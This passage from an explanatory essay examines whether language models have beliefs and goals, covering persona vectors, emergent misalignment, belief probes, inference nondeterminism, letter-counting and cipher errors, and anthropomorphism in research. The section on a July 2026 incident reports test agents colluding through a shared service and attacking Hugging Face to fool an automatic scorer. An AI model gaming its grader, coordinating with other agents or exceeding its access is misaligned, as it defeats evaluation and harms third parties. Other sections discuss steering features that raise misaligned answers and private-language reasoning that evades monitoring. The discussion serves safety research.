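If "malicious" names an inner cause and not just a pattern in behaviour, researchers should be able to find something in the network that corresponds to it and change it. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call persona vectors. They recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, after instructions to be evil and after instructions to be kind. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

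*v* = mean activity (evil) − mean activity (kind)

An experimenter can strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of *v* to the network's activity while it is writing, or weaken the trait by subtracting one. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering agreement) and a tendency to make things up, and that adding them produced the matching behaviour. Instructions and further training both shifted the network along the same vectors, as we would expect if both work by changing the persona.

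In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) broke the activity of four openly available models into simpler features. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Adjusting features in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

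*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether such features are by-products of the harmful training by extracting a group of persona directions before that training began. It reports that intervening on these directions could both produce and prevent the misalignment, and it compares each effect with that of random directions. The paper notes a difficulty with single vectors, since the network came to represent a trait along other directions when Chen and colleagues penalised its vector during training. It also cites researchers who find emergent misalignment and its remedies less robust than earlier reports suggested.

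These interventions support the claim that persona traits are inner causes, but traits are not beliefs or goals. Chalmers, discussing a feature that other researchers had labelled "sycophancy", notes that a person can be sycophantic without having the goal, or even the concept, of sycophancy. Likewise, if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we identified the whole sentence, it could express a goal, a belief or a supposition.

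### Reading beliefs from mechanisms

Chalmers wants researchers to work towards a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important beliefs, goals and similar states. In his chess example, the log would record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. It could also record which states were reasons for others. He would accept states that play the roles of beliefs and goals even if the system has no mind in the ordinary sense.

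Chalmers decides what an internal state represents by considering both the information it carries and how the system uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested both in a network they had trained on the board game Othello. Their probe could read from the network's activity whether a square held a black or a white tile. When they altered the activity as though the tile had changed colour, the network's moves suited the altered board, so the network was using its internal map of the board to choose moves.

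Everyday beliefs are harder to identify in a model. Kevin Meng and colleagues found activity in a language model that mattered for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed the model so that it answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But a model edited this way did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would draw both conclusions. The edit therefore affected more than changing a single entry in Block's table of conversations would, but less than a change of belief would. Chalmers adds that probes need examples whose truth somebody already knows, and that it isn't obvious how to extend them from beliefs to goals.

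Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a more basic objection. A person can accept a claim, meaning act on it, without believing it. For example, a barrister may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Both belief and acceptance influence what people say, and both have to be fairly consistent, so a probe that predicts whether a network treats a sentence as true may be detecting either. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what people accept varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the network's behaviour to tell belief from acceptance.

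Suppose a user tells a dialogue model that a bridge can carry ten tonnes, and the model routes a delivery van over it. To find out whether the persona believes the claim, a tester could change the van to a school bus, show the model a photograph of a five-tonne limit sign, or explain that the route is for a short story. If the model questions the figure only when children are on board, the persona is better described as accepting the figure than as believing it. This distinction is especially important for dialogue models, because users who ask a model to play a part are asking it to accept things that the Assistant would otherwise deny.

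Friedman and Duede propose varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the conversation so far. They compare this with research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body, but didn't realise that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. They then discovered a mechanism for filtering those signals.

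The objection is sound against a probe used on its own. It is weaker against Chalmers's programme as a whole, because he also asks how a system uses its internal states, and a researcher can alter a state and repeat the bridge tests. Behavioural evidence alone is also limited, because several sets of beliefs and goals may fit the same actions. Researchers should therefore use varied behavioural tests to decide which state to look for, then intervene on the network to check that they have found it.

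### Why agents attacked, and how they could

An incident in July 2026 needed both kinds of explanation. OpenAI was testing AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the findings of outside investigators in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

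The investigators explained the agents' actions in terms of goals and beliefs. Many agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, not at stealing answers. The agents already had a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, this belief was false, because OpenAI had no such check. Someone who knew only how the scorer worked would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop.

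The system's design explains how the attack was possible. The agents shared an internal service that did not keep its users' activity separate, so they could notice and contact one another. If the service had isolated them, they could not have cooperated through it, even with the same goals. Engineers can close this route by separating the agents, whatever the agents want. They can also take away a reason to look for such a route by removing the impossible tasks.

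The evidence about goals comes partly from reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, and Chalmers warns that such reasoning is often wrong about what produced a model's answer. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". But the actions of the agents being studied support the same conclusion about their goals. METR estimates that most of their activity on the message board in the two days before the attack consisted of collective attempts to fool the scorer.

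## Where beliefs and goals mislead about a dialogue model

A goal and a false belief explained why the agents attacked Hugging Face. People often make wrong predictions when they use the same kind of explanation for a dialogue model that gives two answers to one question, miscounts the letters in a word or garbles a simple code. The model can change its answer for no reason, while a person who changes his mind usually has one. It can also miscount three letters in one reply and solve an equation in the next, though a person who can't count to three will also be bad at sums.

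### Different answers to the same question

Dialogue models normally choose each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. It often doesn't, and a user who notices may conclude that the model has changed its mind.

In an experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so it would be odd to describe the difference as a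 change of mind about where he was born.

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

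Thinking Machines found that the order of the additions varies with the number of requests a server handles together. The order was commonly thought to vary because a chip's many processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but repeating the same multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. The fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of this batch of requests, so another user's question can alter the last digit of a sum computed for the reply about Feynman, although no information passes between the two conversations. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that digit can decide which one comes out, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

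To test this explanation, the company rewrote the relevant programs so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical. However, an early version of the rewritten programs was slower than the usual software, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

Other work confirms the cause and shows that the problem persists. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy at temperature zero varied substantially across them with a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all with a 32-bit one. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the variation affects final answers and code as well as wording. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested ten models,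 and the answers of the only one fixed at temperature zero matched each other no more often than the other models' answers.

Rounding explains why a model gave one reply instead of another, but not why the two were almost equally likely. If half of its replies advise a patient to see a doctor today and half advise waiting, it is reasonable to describe the persona as undecided. The description is also useful, because the patient can infer from it that slightly different wording might change the advice.

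An experimenter can also check whether different answers follow from different reasoning. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a model writes five lines of reasoning about the same case and gives five probability estimates after each. If the estimates differ between lines of reasoning but agree within each one, the reasoning accounts for the variation, and it makes some sense to say that the model reached a different view.

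### Letters in a word

When a language model miscounts the letter *r* in "strawberry", the usual explanation is that it never receives the letters, though the mistake can make it look careless or suggest that it has a false belief about the spelling. The word may arrive as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", each of which the network handles as a unit. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives this explanation and reports that GPT-4o had a significant failure rate when asked to count the Rs in 7,790 English words.

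However, tokens don't make counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of Rs in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A network has a finite vocabulary of tokens, so it could in principle store a count for each and add up the counts. Networks also hold a lot of information about spelling. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and it got 99.9 per cent of them right.

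If tokens caused the miscounts, accuracy should depend on how the software divides the word. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested this with seven models and strings of 4 to 10 characters. When the models had to count a letter, the correlation between the number of tokens and a correct answer averaged only −0.05. The correlation was stronger for the length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when the models had to find where a letter first occurs. On that task, the models did worse if the letter was inside a long token (an average correlation of −0.23), and their overall accuracy was 44 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for counting.

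In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of tokens when they compared English words with random strings of the same lengths on most of their tasks. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. They would have been expected to be harder if the difficulty were unfamiliar text. The software cuts random strings into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters instead of 3.2, so each token hides fewer letters.

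When the models had to give the length of an English word without reasoning first, their accuracy fell from 97.7 per cent for one-token words to 46.2 per cent for words of six or more tokens. That fall is harder to interpret, because words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and Uzan and Pinter found that length itself matters. On this evidence, tokens make some questions about letters harder, especially questions about position, but do not fully explain the miscounted Rs.

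Some models hardly seem to count letters at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several small open models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, typically "1". Asking about several words would show that the answer had little to do with the word. Somebody who saw only the reply about "strawberry" might wrongly say that the model believed the word had one R.

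A user can separate these possibilities by asking the model to write out the letters one at a time and then count them. If it succeeds, it could already spell the word and count, and the difficulty was in combining the two. If it misspells the word, it seems more reasonable to ascribe to it a false belief about the spelling.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models now answer the plain question correctly, but it also shows ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failing on slight variants in November 2025. Its examples are screenshots selected from a few attempts, so they don't show how often the models fail.

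Larni and colleagues tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones usually scored at least 90 per cent on simple tasks such as recognising palindromes. But when the models were given four worked examples and had to copy out the text between two numbered positions in a document of several hundred words, none scored above 6.75 per cent. Extra reasoning didn't always help. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes less reliably with its reasoning switched on (88.6 per cent) than with it off (95.2 per cent), whereas we would expect a careless person to do better when told to slow down.

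### Improbable answers

Letter counting was a known weakness before anyone explained it. *Embers of Autoregression* is more impressive because McCoy and colleagues derived the weaknesses from the training objective before looking for them. They argued that a network trained to predict internet text would do better when the correct answer was probable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They also expected it to do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and expected the probability of the input to matter less than the probability of the answer.

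McCoy and colleagues based one task on rot-13, a cipher that people use in online forums to hide spoilers. It moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". Anyone who can decode one message by counting along the alphabet can decode them all. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some of the words with less likely ones of the same length, and made a third, very improbable set by shuffling the words in each sentence of the second.

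| Task given to GPT-4 | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% for an ordinary sentence | 13% for an improbable one |
| Reverse a sequence of words | 97% when the answer is an ordinary sentence | 53% when it is improbable |
| Encode a sentence in rot-13 | 21% for an ordinary sentence | 11% for an improbable one |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% for the commonest version | 23% for a rare version |

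In each of the following errors, GPT-4 replaced an improbable answer with a more probable one. It decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users". When it had to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that appears much more often in text. Somebody who assumed that GPT-4 knew how to decode and count would have to treat these errors as unrelated slips.

McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule:

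*P*(answer | message) ∝ *P*(message | answer) × *P*(answer)

Suppose a network's rough decoding makes "Annathon" fit the coded letters nine times as well as "Annabeth", but "Annabeth" is 50 times as common in text. The odds are then 50 to 9 in favour of "Annabeth", a probability of about 85 per cent. If the network decoded more exactly, so that "Annathon" fitted 1,000 times as well, the odds would be 20 to 1 in favour of "Annathon", the correct name. With perfect decoding, how common each name is would make no difference. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network performs this calculation, only that its behaviour should look as if it did. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as computational-level analysis, which starts from the problem a system has to solve rather than from its parts.

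People do something similar when they read bad handwriting, so an observer could repair the mental-state model by adding that GPT-4 guesses at words it can't make out. Stich's "soft line" would allow this kind of defect. But the observer would have learned about the guessing from the training objective or the errors themselves, since nothing in the idea of a competent code-breaker suggests it.

The example suggests that more careful decoding should reduce the effect but may not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. It decoded ciphers much more accurately than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended on the answer's probability, ranging from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended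 to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers.

The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but returned when the tasks were harder. For example, when all the words began with *i*, o1-preview sorted them less accurately into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but used far more reasoning than it did for first letters.

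Evidence from 2025 is thinner. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places. The answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o gave "ranker zlmqwe", turning the first nonsense word into an English one. In one of the rot-13 error counts in *CipherBank* (2025), wrongly decoded names were the largest class, at 38.3 per cent. This would make sense if models rely on context, because context helps less with names than with ordinary words, but a count of errors doesn't test that explanation.

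These percentages may not hold for the newest models, which are considerably better at reasoning. Many products can also decode the message by writing a short program, which is unaffected by how common a name is. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others, so a model that gets everything right doesn't refute them. To see whether the effect remains, a tester would have to use longer messages or more complicated ciphers until errors appeared again.

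### An author's limits or a character's aims

These errors are awkward for the persona selection model, which attributes a dialogue model's conduct largely to a rather human character. Marks and colleagues reply that such errors reflect the limits of the network as an author, not the aims of the character. They imagine a story in which somebody states that water boils at 50°C, and consider three explanations:

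- The author knows better and wants the character to be wrong.
- The author can't write the character any better, perhaps because he believes it himself.
- The line has some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message in the digits.

Only the coded message would be evidence against the persona selection model, because in the other cases the author is still doing his best to write the character. Marks and colleagues think that when an assistant miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", the network probably doesn't have the right number either.

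They extend the defence to stranger behaviour. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its reply by calling it incorrect and then took that back. Their best guess is that the network had two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, as somebody who knows arithmetic and as somebody who answers "no" to suspiciously easy questions. They compare it to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. A simpler account is that the model has a habit of starting with "No" when asked a yes-or-no question about arithmetic. A tester could compare the two accounts by adding that this is not a trick question, which ought to remove any suspicion but might well leave a habit unchanged.

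The defence is convincing for letter counting, because the errors vary with things that make the task harder, such as the length of the word. But if the author's mistakes could explain every odd reply, no behaviour could count against the persona selection model.

Checking whether the errors depend on their consequences is one way to test the defence. Suppose a dialogue model miscounts votes from some lists of names. If it makes more mistakes in longer lists, whichever candidate gains, it has probably reached a limit of its ability. If the mistakes keep favouring one candidate in lists of equal length, difficulty doesn't explain them. If neither the Assistant's known preferences nor the user's instructions explain the bias either, something other than the character is influencing the text.

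A limit on the network's ability should also affect every character it writes. If the network gets the Rs right when it continues a spelling textbook but wrong when it writes the Assistant's reply to the same question, it could have answered correctly. It might be portraying the Assistant as a poor speller, in which case the Assistant should make other spelling mistakes too. If the Assistant doesn't, the coded message becomes more plausible.

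Marks and colleagues report some behaviour that the Assistant's role doesn't obviously explain. Outside any conversation, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document with instructions for making anthrax, and it always changed the subject. As in the coin-flip test, the text contained no Assistant whose preferences could explain this. The most modest interpretation is that training gave the network habits that extend beyond the role, which is a weaker claim than saying it has hidden aims.

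Even if describing the Assistant by its beliefs and goals can be defended, someone who knew all of them would still be surprised by its mistakes. They could predict what the Assistant would attempt, but they would need a design description to predict how well it would do.

### What people expect

These errors do the most damage when people don't expect them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form such expectations. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people judge a language model's chances on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. People generalised consistently enough for software to predict their judgements, but the models' actual successes followed a different pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give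 them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A small model can answer 60 questions out of 100, but it fails so obviously that a user trusts it with only the 20 that look easiest, and it gets 19 of them right. A larger model can answer 90, and it impresses the user so much that they give it all 100. Suppose a right answer earns one point. If a wrong answer loses two points, the small model scores 19 − 2 = 17 and the larger one 90 − 20 = 70. If a wrong answer loses 20 points, the small model scores 19 − 20 = −1 and the larger one 90 − 200 = −110.

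Thinking of the model as a person makes this mistake easier to make. We expect someone who can explain quantum mechanics to be able to count the letters in a word, because in people those abilities go together. But Vafa and his co-authors measured what people expected, not why, so their results don't show that people were picturing a human mind.

The way a model is introduced also affects what people ascribe to it. Allison Chen and colleagues showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion videos ascribed more mental capacities to the models than the other groups did. The videos changed nothing about the models, so this difference can't be evidence about what the models are like. An observer inclined to say that an assistant wants to help could ask whether he would say so if the same replies came from a product without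 a name or a friendly manner.

### Whether human comparisons narrow research

These influences affect researchers too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that comparing models to humans limits which questions researchers ask and which methods they try. They measured how common such comparisons are with software that estimates whether a human pronoun such as "she" would fit a sentence about a model better than "it" would. By this measure, the share of computer science abstracts with at least one anthropomorphic sentence rose from 34 to 40 per cent between January 2023 and December 2024. Among abstracts about language models, it rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent.

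These figures describe how researchers write, but they don't show that the writing hindered their work. A longer abstract is also more likely to be counted. Ibrahim and Cheng credit human analogies with some important advances, including having a model reason step by step. Their argument therefore depends on whether researchers have overlooked good methods because those methods don't resemble anything people do.

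One of Ibrahim and Cheng's examples is reasoning without words. A model that reasons step by step adds only one token to its text at a time, although the list of numbers it used to choose that token may contain much more information. If the network is comparing two routes to a solution, writing "first" may commit it to one of them. Ibrahim and Cheng cite a 2024 method by Hao and colleagues that skips the token and feeds the list of numbers straight back into the network as its next input. The mathematics of a network doesn't require its intermediate steps to be sentences, and the assumption that they should be seems to come from people's experience of thinking in words.

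Human-like reasoning in words has an advantage unrelated to performance, which is that people can read it. METR's investigators relied partly on the agents' written reasoning to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and they could not have done that with lists of numbers. Similarly, Marks and colleagues argue that reasoning in a private language would undermine attempts to monitor models by reading what they write. Written reasoning can be misleading, as Chalmers warns, but a model is still easier to check with it than without it.

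Another of Ibrahim and Cheng's examples is less persuasive. They describe dividing text into tokens as a human-like approach and recommend feeding models individual bytes (the units in which computers store text) instead. But no human reader divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Reading it byte by byte, which for English means letter by letter, is closer to how children learn to spell. Byte-level input may well be better, since it avoids hiding letters inside tokens, but its success would not show that abandoning human-like approaches improves models. I think the critique works best as a reason to look for alternatives, which then have to be judged on their results.

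### "It only predicts words"

McCoy and colleagues' argument doesn't support rejecting every mental-state description on the grounds that a language model "only predicts words", though someone who has learned about these failures may go that far. They compare language models to Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and finds them again months later. Biologists would expect a bird that lives this way to have a good memory for places, and in tests it did better than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. The nutcracker's way of life explains its memory, and nobody concludes from this that it doesn't really remember.

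Predicting words can likewise require other abilities. Keeping track of what Anna had seen helped in predicting the story about the key, and Marks and colleagues point out that predicting a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some way of multiplying.

In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when the researchers told it to answer as Pangolin. An observer could have predicted this by supposing that the model had learned a fact about Pangolin and would act on it when playing the part. The description "it only predicts words" would not have helped, because it would have been just as true if the model had replied in English.

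Experiments can show whether a particular ascription deserves this kind of trust. In the main test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a model states how probable something is in three formats and makes 13 yes-or-no decisions that may depend on that probability. The experimenters infer a single underlying estimate from the stated probabilities and use it to predict the decisions, then do the reverse. If the predictions succeed in both directions, it is useful to call that estimate a belief, whatever the training objective was. If the stated probabilities don't predict the decisions, anyone relying on what the model will do should go by its decisions.
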